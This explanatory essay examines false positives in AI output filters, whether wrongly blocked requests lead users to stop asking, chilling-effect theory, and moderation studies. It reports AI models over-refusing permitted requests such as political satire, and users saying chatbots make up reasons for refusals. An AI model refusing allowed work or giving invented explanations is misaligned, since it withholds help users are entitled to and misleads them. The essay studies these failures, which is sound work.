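# False Positives in AI Output Filters and the Requests Users Stop Making

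## What an output filter is and how a wrong block can lead to silence

An output filter is an automated check that can block, replace or divert an AI system's answer before the user sees it. It is usually a classifier, a separate program from the AI model, which sorts text or images into categories such as harmless conversation or violent threat. Many products run a similar check on the user's prompt. Companies add these filters to stop answers that could help someone build a weapon, harass a stranger or sexualize a child. If a filter lets a harmful request or answer through, the mistake is called a miss, or false negative. If it stops a request or answer that the company's own policy allows, the mistake is called a false positive, or false alarm.

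A false positive deprives the user of one answer. The user may also conclude that the tool will not handle that kind of request and stop asking. Legal scholars and social scientists use the term "chilling effect" for when people hold back lawful speech because they expect a penalty, a block or a judgement. It is hard to establish whether AI filters cause a chilling effect, because the evidence would consist largely of requests that nobody sent.

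### One request on its way through a product

A user might ask a chatbot for a satirical speech in which a real, sitting mayor vows to execute every pothole in the city. The speech is legal wherever the law protects political satire, and a human editor would easily see that it is a joke.

In many products a classifier reads the prompt first and scores it for each category of harm. The word "execute" beside a real person's name could raise the violence score. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the published rules of 14 text and image tools and then 130 Reddit threads about moderation in six of them. One DALL-E user concluded that the image generator would not accept "headshot" in a portrait request. Text that the user never typed can also trigger a block. Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including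 files, memory and search results, according to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

If the prompt passes, the model itself may still decline. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that also declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is over-refusing. Or the model may write a weakened speech. Reddit users complained to one another about plain or relentlessly positive prose, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to how companies train models, not to moderation systems.

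Another classifier then checks the speech, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, says that a block can come before any text appears or partway through.

The order of these checks differs between products. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation, describes a chat model that can refuse first, followed by a check on the prompt and another on the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that checks the request against policy before it reaches the image system, and then a separate monitor that inspects both the inputs and the result.

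When a check fires, the simplest outcome is a block with a short notice. The product may instead rewrite the request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that in 2023 ChatGPT rewrote image prompts and removed the names of public figures, so the satirist's caricature would no longer depict a specific person. Some products pass the flagged request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with its Fable models. A product can also limit its help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for one such safeguard and made it visible.

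A wrong block may also affect the user's account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies. If false alarms count as violations, a user with several of them would face more. Only five of the 14 tools that Gao and colleagues studied clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, so a user whose speech disappeared usually had nowhere to complain. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2025. These figures don't show how many single requests a filter stopped by mistake, and Anthropic also closes accounts for reasons unrelated to content, such as registration from an unsupported location.

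### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 requests in a day and its policy allows 9,900 of them. The numbers are invented, but the layout is standard.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids the request | 90 (correct blocks) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Policy allows the request | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (correct passes) | 9,900 |

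The false-positive rate is the share of allowed requests that the filter blocks, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of forbidden requests that it lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Even at a 2% false-positive rate, more than two thirds of the blocked requests in this table were allowed, because allowed requests so heavily outnumber forbidden ones.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold the company chooses. Lowering the threshold might catch 96 of the 100 forbidden requests but raise the false positives from 198 to 500. Only a classifier whose scores separated the two groups perfectly would avoid this tradeoff. The rates also depend on who is asking. Microsoft, which sells a filter with adjustable severity levels, trained and tested its main text categories in eight languages and warns that false-positive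 rates may vary in others.

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from a machine-learning course, explains the same table with a spam filter, whose false positives are legitimate emails in the spam folder. The comparison is imperfect because the owner of a mailbox can open the spam folder and recover the email, but the satirist cannot retrieve a speech that the filter has withheld. A request that the satirist never sends also does not appear in any of the table's four cells.

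*PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a research filter on ordinary harmless traffic. On text, they blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of prompts and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers. The rate was probably higher for prompts because a prompt check has to predict what the model will write, while an answer check has the text itself. On traffic that mixed text and images, the rates stayed below 1%. But on two benchmarks of harmless prompts that look harmful, most versions blocked more than 13%. Someone who writes political satire or crime fiction is probably blocked at a rate closer to the benchmark figure than to the average, and that experience would shape what they ask next.

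### Error, policy and over-refusal

Users tend to say "censorship" whenever a product withholds something lawful. Three different causes hide under the word, and they call for different remedies.

The filter may have made an error under its own policy. Anthropic defines false positives this way, as cases where a classifier flags content outside the scope the company set for it. If the policy allows satire of politicians but the filter blocks the pothole speech, that is a false positive, and a better classifier or a higher threshold could fix it.

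A policy may also forbid lawful speech on purpose. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E models had safeguards intended to prevent any image of a public figure. If a user asked for a cartoon of the mayor and got nothing, the system was working as designed. In March 2025 OpenAI dropped the general ban for adults and said the change allowed uses in satirical and political speech. After that, a filter that blocked the same harmless cartoon was making a mistake, even though the law had not changed. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, described the change as a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas". Even vendors cannot always tell a bad rule from a bad classifier. Microsoft tells customers that if wrong results persist after every adjustment, the fault probably lies in the policy definition or in the model.

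The remaining cause is the AI model itself refusing allowed requests, with no filter involved. In OpenAI's tests of its 2025 image generator, the filters alone scored 94.1% on a measure of not refusing allowed requests when the prompts came from people hired to attack the safeguards. Once the chat model could refuse as well, that score fell to 85.6%, while the score for avoiding unsafe images rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%. Loosening only the filters would have removed less than half of the wrong refusals in this test. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, the scores for not refusing allowed requests were nearly the same, at 99.6% for the filters alone and 99.3% for the whole system.

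To users, the causes look alike. Reddit users told one another that asking the chatbot for a reason was pointless because it either could not give one or made one up, and Gao and colleagues found the same complaint about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers get more information, though the labels have been inconsistent. In June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both reach developers under the label "refusal", with an extra field to identify the classifier. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* now lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers could not readily tell which Claude model had answered them.

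Most studies of users therefore observe refusals but cannot determine which layer caused them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could partly separate the layers because it had the technical error codes. It sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. A safety filter blocked the request in 2% of cases, and in 77% the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. These figures come from harmful prompts sent through a developer interface, so they are a poor guide to how a consumer app handles satire, but they do suggest some caution about blaming filters for every refusal in a chat log.

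### What users can do after a wrong block

The satirist has five options, and they leave very different traces.

| Response | What the satirist does | What the filter's records hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Sends the same prompt again | A second request |
| Reword | Writes "abolish" for "execute", or drops the mayor's name | A new and often milder request |
| Give up the task | Closes the window without a speech | The original block, then nothing |
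| Give up the genre | Stops asking for political satire | Nothing |
| Leave for another tool | Takes the idea to a product with looser filters or none | Nothing; another company may have the request |

A filter can record only the requests people send, so retrying and rewording are the only responses to a block that it records. In the records, giving up the task looks the same as losing interest or finishing the speech by hand, and a user who leaves the service looks like any other customer who cancelled.

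Retrying a blocked request often fails, and Anthropic tells developers that the same model will usually refuse it again. Image generators are less predictable because each attempt produces a different picture, and one may pass. Rewording works more often but takes effort; a ChatGPT user in the Reddit sample described redoing a message ten times to find the words that set off the filter. Rewording can also hide the fact that the user didn't get what they wanted. If the satirist removes the mayor's name and the speech goes through, the records show a block and then a success, even though the user had to settle for a joke about mayors in general. With practice, the user may soften the prompt before sending it. The filter then passes the harmless request, and the company has no sign that anything is missing.

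OpenAI's head of model behavior described this kind of loss in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which lists ideas "that never materialize" among the drawbacks of restrictive rules.

### The causal chain

The claim that false positives silence people involves three steps: a filter wrongly blocks a lawful request, the block changes what the user expects from the tool, and the user then makes fewer lawful attempts than they otherwise would have. Gao and colleagues quote a former DALL-E user who described this sequence. After too many warnings "for nothing", the user described thinking of something to try, "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not trying anything". The user finally stopped using the tool. This one account shows that the sequence can happen, but not how common it is or whether the warnings were mistaken.

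To show that a block was wrong, a researcher needs the text of the request and the policy in force at the time. Without the policy, the researcher can mistake a deliberate ban for an error. Users may also stop making requests after a ban or an over-refusal, but a more accurate filter would not bring those requests back.

The change in what users expect is harder to observe, and how broad it is matters more than whether it happens. After the pothole speech, one user may learn to avoid the word "execute", another may conclude that politics is off limits, and a third may give up on the product. Companies sometimes push users toward the broader lesson. OpenAI's page on account warnings advises people to avoid prompts that "may result in disallowed content", so they have to guess what the filter will block and avoid anything close to it. The wording of a refusal could also matter. Li and colleagues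 found that 70% of the models' refusals were based on ethical grounds. They suggest, though they did not test this on users, that the reason a model gives may affect whether users rephrase, change their behavior or come to distrust it.

A drop in a user's requests is evidence of silencing only when compared with an estimate of what the user would have asked without the block. Users can lose interest in mayors and potholes for unrelated reasons. They may also take a request to another tool, which researchers call displacement. Displacement should be counted separately because the speech still gets written, but one company's traffic data cannot distinguish it from silence. People can also be silenced without ever being blocked. Someone who reads complaints on Reddit may come to expect a block and decide never to try satire, and a study that follows only blocked users will miss that person.

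## Why mistaken blocks might deter people who did nothing wrong

The theory behind this worry comes from American free-speech law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel law that made critics of public officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that such a rule could deter people from making even true claims, because they might doubt they could prove them in court or fear the expense of trying. They would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Jonathon Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) treats the passage as a classic example of the idea.

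### Schauer's argument from error

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the idea its standard form. Frederick Schauer described it as a branch of decision theory, the study of how rational people choose when they are unsure what will happen. His argument has six steps:

1. Courts make mistakes. Legal rules are imprecise, and the outcome of a case depends on many people.
2. Speakers know this. Even someone who is sure that a statement is lawful has to allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise.
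3. A wrong verdict can mean a fine, prison or damages, and an innocent defendant still has to pay for a defense. Cautious people give these risks a lot of weight.
4. Some people therefore keep lawful speech to themselves.
5. Free speech has special value, so silencing a lawful speaker by mistake does more harm than sparing an unlawful one by mistake.
6. Nobody can eliminate the mistakes, but judges and lawmakers can choose which kind a rule will produce more often. They should choose rules that err on the side of speech.

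When a libel law stops someone from publishing a lie, it is working, and Schauer called that kind of deterrence benign. He was concerned about the lawful speech that such a law also deters.

In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court required officials who sue for libel to show that the speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless about its truth. This rule leaves some false claims unpunished so that people with true ones will dare to speak. A company makes a similar tradeoff when it raises its filter's threshold. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, later modeled this tradeoff as a question of how much evidence a court should demand.

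### Penney's argument from conformity

Penney agrees that uncertainty makes people hold back but thinks Schauer was wrong about why. Psychologists have found that people often do not weigh costs and benefits the way Schauer assumed, and many do not know what the law says. Reviews of research on criminal punishment put its deterrent effect at "modest to negligible". People also hold back when they face no punishment. Penney's earlier study found that readers avoided Wikipedia articles on terrorism after news of government surveillance, although reading them was legal.

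In Penney's account, people who are unsure how to act look to what others do or approve of and follow it. He draws on a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who asked people in a dark room to judge how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but seemed to move because of an optical illusion, so there was no obvious right answer. People's estimates varied when they were alone but converged when they answered aloud in groups of three, and they kept to the shared figure when Sherif later tested them alone again. Penney also cites experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, who found that people rely more on social norms as a legal rule becomes more ambiguous.

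If Penney is right, the loss includes both silence and a shift toward safer, more conventional speech. The satirist with the pothole speech might still use the chatbot every day, but to write birthday toasts instead of satire. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, had already argued that people under surveillance conform to what they take to be the group's norms, sometimes without noticing. Users who don't notice the change could not report it in a survey.

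In the published response *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, Levy finds Penney's shift in focus from self-censorship to conformity persuasive and values it for the new empirical questions it raises. Penney's 2025 book, *Chilling Effects*, expands the theory with a taxonomy of chilling effects and a framework for hard cases.

Some of the evidence for the theory is weaker than Sherif's. Penney relies on studies in which people behave better when they see a picture of eyes, and he acknowledges that two meta-analyses found no such effect on generosity. Other reviews support an effect on antisocial behavior such as lying. We can't infer much from either result about whether a person will ask a chatbot for a rude poem about a mayor.

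### Where the two accounts disagree about a filter

Both accounts start from uncertainty, so under either one, vague rules should make people more cautious. The accounts differ on which product changes would help. Schauer wrote about courts, and Penney's article is about laws, surveillance and social media, so the predictions below are inferences from their premises.

| Change to the product | If users calculate risk | If users follow perceived norms |
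|---|---|---|
| The company promises that wrong blocks will never count against an account | More requests that look risky | Little change |
| The product displays political satire it has written for other people | More requests only if users had overestimated the block rate | More requests for satire |
| The refusal scolds the user but carries no penalty | Little change | Fewer requests, including on related subjects |
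| The company guarantees that no employee will read chats | Little change if blocks carry no penalty | More unconventional requests |

Suppose the product explains to the satirist that the filter misread "execute" and that the account is in good standing. If the satirist is calculating risk, they now expect fewer blocks and no penalty, and should try again. But if they are following norms, they have learned little about whether people normally ask for this sort of thing.

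If the notice calls the request inappropriate but carries no penalty, the calculating user learns at most which requests are a waste of time. The other user has received a moral judgement and may stop requesting political humor altogether. Li and colleagues found that refusals on ethical grounds are common, at least in response to harmful prompts.

Penney favors laws that require transparency about data collection, because people who know what is going on have less reason to fall back on the norm. But the content of an explanation matters more in his theory than in Schauer's. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, argue that law can shape norms as well as punish, and that a law against online abuse can encourage its victims to speak. A chatbot that openly offered to write satire might have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

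### The sceptics

Leslie Kendrick accepts the intuition that people speak less when a penalty becomes more likely, but in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013) she disputes that anyone can derive a precise legal rule from it. To show that a law chills speech, someone has to predict what speakers would have done without it, and then predict how they would behave under a new rule in order to choose a remedy. Her article covers litigation data, quantitative comparisons, interviews and economic models, and according to Penney she judged the empirical basis weak.

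Kendrick's main example is the speaker's state of mind. US courts ask whether a person accused of incitement intended to cause lawless action, but in obscenity cases they ask whether the distributor knew, or was reckless about, what the material contained. Courts and commentators have justified such tests as protection against chilling. Kendrick replies that the evidence is far too coarse to show why different kinds of speech need different tests.

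With filters, too, knowing that people hold back does not tell a company which remedy to choose. Suppose a company somehow learned that a tenth of the satirists among its users had stopped asking for satire. It could raise the filter's threshold for blocking, publish clearer rules, stop counting blocks against accounts or let users appeal. Any of the last three might bring back more satire than a higher threshold would, while letting through less harm.

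Bedi, another legal scholar, observes that judges, academics and journalists invoke the chilling effect so often that lawyers treat its existence as self-evident, but courts have sometimes been much stricter. Askin (2009), in *Chilling Effect*, describes a 1972 Supreme Court case in which activists challenged the army's files on political protesters. The Court ruled 5–4 against them, partly because it reasoned that people willing to sue in public had obviously not been chilled. That reasoning was unfair to the activists, but research on filters faces a similar problem, because a researcher who collects complaints may miss the users who quietly gave up.

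Other doubters point to how much people still say. After the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, the law professor Eric Posner asked for any evidence that Americans had become less politically active. David Sklansky, also a law professor, noted that people went on sharing personal details online. Penney replies that people who conform still talk but say blander things. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both silence and continued speech are then consistent with chilling. A researcher would need an independent measure of blandness and would have to show that blandness rose because of the filter.

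Penney also answers that a growing number of studies find chilling effects, and that the open questions are now why they occur and how large they are. He concedes that ordinary statutes are likely to chill people only rarely and weakly, but he expects much stronger effects when enforcement targets a particular person. An AI company can answer Kendrick's objection more easily than a court can, because it can change its filter for a random group of users and compare their requests with everyone else's, which no judge can do with a libel law.

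Another objection is to Schauer's fifth step, the claim that wrongly silencing speech is the worse mistake. In *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, the legal scholar Helen Norton notes that people also speak less, or differently, when someone else's speech makes them fear for their safety. If an image generator lets through a picture meant to frighten a journalist, that mistake may silence the journalist. A comic speech about potholes threatens nobody. The case for allowing speech when in doubt is therefore stronger for some requests than for others, and a single threshold for all requests would ignore that difference.

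### From courts to chatbots

Schauer was writing about punishments by the state, such as prison, fines, civil liability and the loss of government benefits. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as the indirect result of a government action. That definition does not cover the effects of a company's own decision to block a joke. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that US courts now treat a platform's moderation as editorial judgment, which the Constitution protects from government interference. If courts take the same view of AI filters, Schauer's advice to err on the side of speech would not bind the companies that run the filters, though they could still choose to follow it.

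Whether users hold back is a question about behavior, and there the legal status of the company matters less than what a block costs. A simple version of Schauer's reasoning makes this visible. Let *v* be the value of the answer to the user, *p* the chance of a wrong block, *c* the cost of a block beyond the lost answer, and *e* the effort of asking. A user who weighs these evenly will ask when

(1 − *p*)*v* > *pc* + *e*

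Suppose the satirist values the speech at 100, puts the effort of typing the request at 5, and expects a 13% chance of a wrong block. *PGuard*'s filters exceeded about that rate on harmless prompts that look harmful. If a block does no further harm, the request has an expected value of 87 for an effort of 5, so the satirist should ask. Holding back would make sense only if the harm from a block exceeded about 630, over six times the value of the speech. Someone who strongly dislikes risk would stop sooner, but an instant, private block that the user can dismiss with a click does far less harm than that. On Schauer's premises, then, an ordinary false positive should deter very little.

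A filter also covers only one chatbot, while a libel law applies to whatever the satirist publishes in any newspaper or on any website. The satirist can still write the speech by hand or use another tool.

Privacy should weaken conformity too. In online experiments in the United States, Morales and Samahita (2025, *Conformity and Silence*) asked people for their views on gender and race and whether they would publish them. Participants expressed less conservative views when they knew their answers might become public. A chatbot request normally has no such audience. But Sherif's participants stuck to the group's answer after the group had gone, so a norm people learn in company may still guide them when they are alone with a chatbot.

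Several features of AI products make users more likely to hold back, however, and the most important is probably the account ban. If the satirist believes that one wrong block in a hundred ends in a lost account, then by the calculation above, holding back is the better choice once the account is worth more than about 63,000, or 630 pothole speeches. That valuation is not absurd for someone who uses the same account for work every day. An identity check would give users even more to lose, because they could not simply register again under another name after a ban, and an embarrassing request would be attached to their real name.

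Vague rules, such as OpenAI's advice on account warnings, make these risks hard to estimate, and cautious people will avoid anything that might be forbidden. But Dru Stevenson, a legal scholar whom Penney cites, expects people who find sanctions impossible to predict to become either too cautious or too careless. A filter that seemed to block at random could therefore lead some users to give up and others to keep trying.

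A block is also more personal than most laws. Penney predicts the strongest effects when a machine enforces a specific rule against a specific person, quickly and with near certainty. A filter responds to one person's words within seconds, although the penalty is usually slight. If the notice reads like a reprimand, the user may feel judged even though no human has seen the request.

Even without fear or pressure from norms, users may stop asking because it seems pointless. In the example above, the satirist should give up if they expect a block more than 95% of the time, even if blocks carry no penalty. Few filters are that strict with harmless requests, but the decision depends on the rate the user expects, and a few early blocks or a friend's complaint could push that expectation far too high. A user who is too optimistic will keep asking and soon discover the real rate, but one who is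 too pessimistic stops asking and so never finds out that the filter would have let the speech through or that the company has since fixed it.

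## What studies of search, takedowns and social media found

Wikipedia and the big social networks keep counts of what people read and post, so researchers can check whether people hold back. The results seem to conflict. People cut back on lawful activity after news of government surveillance and after copyright notices. When Facebook deleted comments under its rules on violence, the people who wrote them broke the rules less often afterwards, but it is less clear whether they also posted less. None of these studies isolates people whom a system punished by mistake, so they provide only indirect evidence about false positives.

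### Reading and posting less after a scare

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked about the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. Penney's Wikipedia study, published in 2016, measured how traffic to articles on terrorism changed after the news. He took the terms that the Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism when it monitors social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and matched them to 48 English Wikipedia articles. The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

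He analyzed the monthly totals as an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month *t* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *t* + *b*₂ × (1 after the event, 0 before) + *b*₃ × (months since the event) + error

If the news frightened readers off at once, *b*₂ is negative. If readership then grew more slowly than before, or shrank, *b*₃ is negative too.

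Across all 48 articles, monthly views immediately fell by about 995,000, or more than 30%, but the trend did not change significantly. In two of the months, however, fighting between Israel and Hamas had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and the trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. The immediate drop therefore appears with or without the Hamas article, but the evidence for a long-term effect depends on leaving it out.

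Traffic to the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that June, so the surveillance news could account for roughly 10 percentage points of the drop. Penney then compared the 30 articles on the most sensitive topics with articles on domestic security agencies. The sensitive articles lost 26% and the agency articles 19%, or 25% and 7% after a correction for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next. He treats the agency articles as unaffected because their drop was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the two groups, and the size of that difference depends on the model. The 415 online raters who judged the topics were not especially fearful. They averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked how likely they would be to avoid the topics if they knew the government was watching.

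The study later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the US Justice Department hired a statistician to rebut it. His *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) points out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the first disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April probably sent readers to articles about explosives. The model also didn't account for the summer dip, when students are away, and the data left out views from mobile phones, whose share of Wikipedia views grew from about 12% to 32% during the study period. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an otherwise admiring review, had also noted that the study counted only desktop views.

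In *Second Penney Declaration* (2019), Penney defended adding the articles together as normal practice for this method. He also tested models with the break in neighboring months and concluded that June fitted best. Salzberg replied that comparing single-break models does not help if the real causes are bombings, wars and school holidays.

The mobile objection weakens the evidence for a long-term decline more than the evidence for a sudden drop, because readers did not all switch to phones in one month. The April peak is a stronger objection to the sudden drop. When Salzberg extended the data and made a rough adjustment for phones, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. However, he and Penney were working for opposing sides, and he offered no model of his own. Some readers probably did stay away in the summer of 2013, but fewer than the headline figure of 30% suggests,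 and there is little evidence that they stayed away for years.

Studies of search engines also found small or brief effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, whose design Penney built on, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%. A later version of their paper adjusted for more variables, and according to Salzberg the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities, and found that people changed their habits immediately but soon changed them back.

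A copyright notice resembles a personal accusation. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, copyright owners can demand that a platform take down a post, and software now sends many of these demands automatically. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) studied 9,818 Twitter accounts that received such a notice in January or February 2020, which they found through Lumen, a database of takedown notices. They used an interrupted time series analysis of 5,171,111 tweets to compare activity before and after the notice. On average, the accounts tweeted less afterward, and their daily number of tweets, which had been rising, began to fall.

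Chance alone would produce either change less than once in a thousand times. But with five million tweets, even a very small change can pass that test, so passing it doesn't measure how much people stopped saying. People are also more likely to receive a notice when they are posting a lot, such as clips from a football match, and their activity would fall back afterwards even without a notice. Comparing them with equally busy accounts that received no notice would help separate the effect of the notice from this ordinary decline.

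We also don't know how many of the notices were wrong. EFF (2020), a digital-rights group, cites a study of automated takedown requests in which 4.2% clearly targeted the wrong material and 7.3% involved possibly lawful expression. If the Twitter notices were similar, most of the recipients had posted something that infringed copyright. But the decline covers all of their tweets, most of which nobody had objected to.

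### Deleted comments and what their authors did next

Facebook's comment moderation works much like an AI output filter. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, West and Cheng, who worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, studied a classifier for violence and incitement. Their data covered 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult users in the United States posted in the summer of 2022. The classifier has two thresholds. Facebook hides a comment from the default view if its score passes the lower one. If the score passes the higher one, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author, and it suspends authors with a recent violation from posting for a day.

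Comparing these authors with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threatening comments probably differ from other users in many ways. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which works like this:

1. Take each user's first comment that scored within five percentage points of the deletion threshold.
2. Assume that comments just below the threshold, and the people who wrote them, are almost the same as those just above it. The only thing that changes sharply at the threshold is the chance that Facebook deletes the comment.
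3. Count what each author posts over the next 7, 14, 21 or 28 days, and how much of it Facebook hides or deletes.
4. Fit a line to these counts on each side of the threshold, giving the most weight to the comments nearest to it, and measure the jump between the two lines at the threshold.
5. Divide that jump by the jump in the chance of deletion.

The last step is necessary because the threshold doesn't fully determine which comments are deleted. Facebook deletes some lower-scoring comments after other users report them, and other systems keep some higher-scoring ones from being deleted. If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and users just above it wrote one fewer comment on average, the estimated effect of a deletion would be two fewer comments, because the threshold caused a deletion for only half of those users.

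For people with no recent violation, the results were as follows. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Period after the deletion | Change in posts and comments | Change in the number Facebook hid or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 days | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 days | −3.95 (−9.38 to +1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
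| 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to +6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

People whose comments fell just below the threshold wrote an average of about 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook acted on an average of 0.23 comments per person. Compared with those averages, a deletion cut a week's commenting by about a third and later violations by about half. The fall in violations persisted through all four periods, while the fall in commenting shrank and was no longer statistically significant by the third week. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

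The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. After 28 days, the true effect could be anything from ten fewer comments to six more, so the first week's loss may have disappeared or doubled. Some of the first week's drop in violations came from people commenting a third less, which would reduce violations even if they wrote exactly as before. By a rough calculation from the averages, violations per comment also fell by about a quarter. People with an earlier violation also broke the rules less after a deletion, but the estimates of how much they commented are too imprecise to show whether they commented more or less.

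The measure of rule-breaking is a more serious problem for studying false positives. The researchers counted how often Facebook hid or deleted something, whether or not Facebook was right, and did not read individual comments. Facebook acknowledges in its policy that people often threaten violence "in non-serious ways". If it deletes a joke about executing potholes and the user stops making such jokes, the count of violations may fall, and the loss of those jokes would look like better compliance.

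Hiding a comment, which involves no warning, had no detectable effect on its author. People may therefore react more to the warning than to losing an audience, although the hidden comments also had lower scores than the deleted ones. The deletion figures may also be too low, because they compare deleted comments with comments that Facebook mostly hid rather than left alone.

Deletions also reduced commenting by people who didn't know about them. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion led to about 13 fewer later comments, or about 7 fewer when the researchers excluded those by the deleted comment's author. The other participants saw no sign of the deletion, so fear can't explain why they wrote less. They probably had less to argue about. The same may be true of the deleted comment's author, who gets no replies to answer.

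### A randomized test on Twitter

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, ran an experiment without Twitter's cooperation. He collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter the day after they appeared. Reporting raised the share that Twitter removed within three weeks by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of 66%. The reported users did not become less active. Their estimated time on Twitter rose by 7.5%, and the hateful share of their tweets fell by 1.8%, but neither change was statistically significant.

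The experiment shows that reporting hateful tweets has little average effect on the people who posted them, but it is weak evidence that moderation does not silence people, because it can't rule out a large effect on the few whom Twitter punished. Reporting led to 42 extra removals, or 1.4% of the 3,000 reported tweets. If those 42 people had all halved their activity, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.7%. Jiménez-Durán also found signs of less visible penalties, such as temporary locks, for 6.6% of the accounts he reported. If those people had halved their activity too, the average would have fallen by about 4%, which is smaller than the 7.5% rise that he could not distinguish from chance.

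The people the reported tweets had replied to, however, spent about 10% more time on Twitter over the next three weeks, or ten extra minutes a week. The increase was 13.4% when human readers had judged the tweet to be an attack. This supports Norton's argument that speech a platform lets through can also silence people, so a count of lost speech should include what people stop saying because of posts a filter missed.

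In a second experiment, Jiménez-Durán surveyed 3,000 American Twitter users. He told some that Twitter acts on 3.6% of hateful tweets and others that it acts on 9.1%. Both figures were true, under different definitions of hate. He then asked how much money they would want to give up social media for a week. The answers averaged about $34 in both groups. This suggests that people don't value social media less when they expect more moderation, though he did not ask what they would still be willing to post.

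Before seeing the figures, the participants guessed how often Twitter acts on hateful tweets. Their median guess was 36%, which was too high. Users of AI products may also overestimate how strict filters are.

### Posts that people never sent

Everyone in the Facebook and Twitter studies had posted something. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer instead counted posts and comments that people began to type and then abandoned. They followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and recorded whether someone had entered text without posting it within ten minutes, but not what the text said. They found that 71% of the users did this at least once. Users held back posts more often than comments, and Das and Kramer concluded that people were thinking mainly of their audience.

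So people often leave writing unsent even without a filter. But an abandoned draft is not always self-censorship. The person may have lost interest, been interrupted or decided that a joke was not funny. The count also misses anyone who thought of a post but never started typing, and the study did not compare strict and lenient moderation. The count roughly indicates how much people normally discard, and a study of filters would have to find more than that to show an effect.

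The highest figure for self-censorship comes from China. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) surveyed users of Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter. Of the 523 people who had used it and gave valid responses, 90.4% said they censored themselves. Most said this made them less willing to express themselves. They held back most on current events and the pandemic, and less on humor and video games.

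The 90.4% describes the survey's respondents, not Weibo users in general. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, and one of them posted the survey to about 3,000 followers, many of whom were already angry about censorship. They also screened participants with a question about self-censorship. Four fifths of the respondents were women, and 70% were between 18 and 24.

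Even with a perfect sample, we could learn little from the survey about a chatbot in a country with free speech. When asked why they censored themselves, 61% of respondents mentioned the risk of suspension and 48% the risk of a police summons. Weibo suspended two of the researchers' own accounts for distributing the survey. Someone who asks a chatbot for a rude speech about a mayor faces no comparable risk in most democracies.

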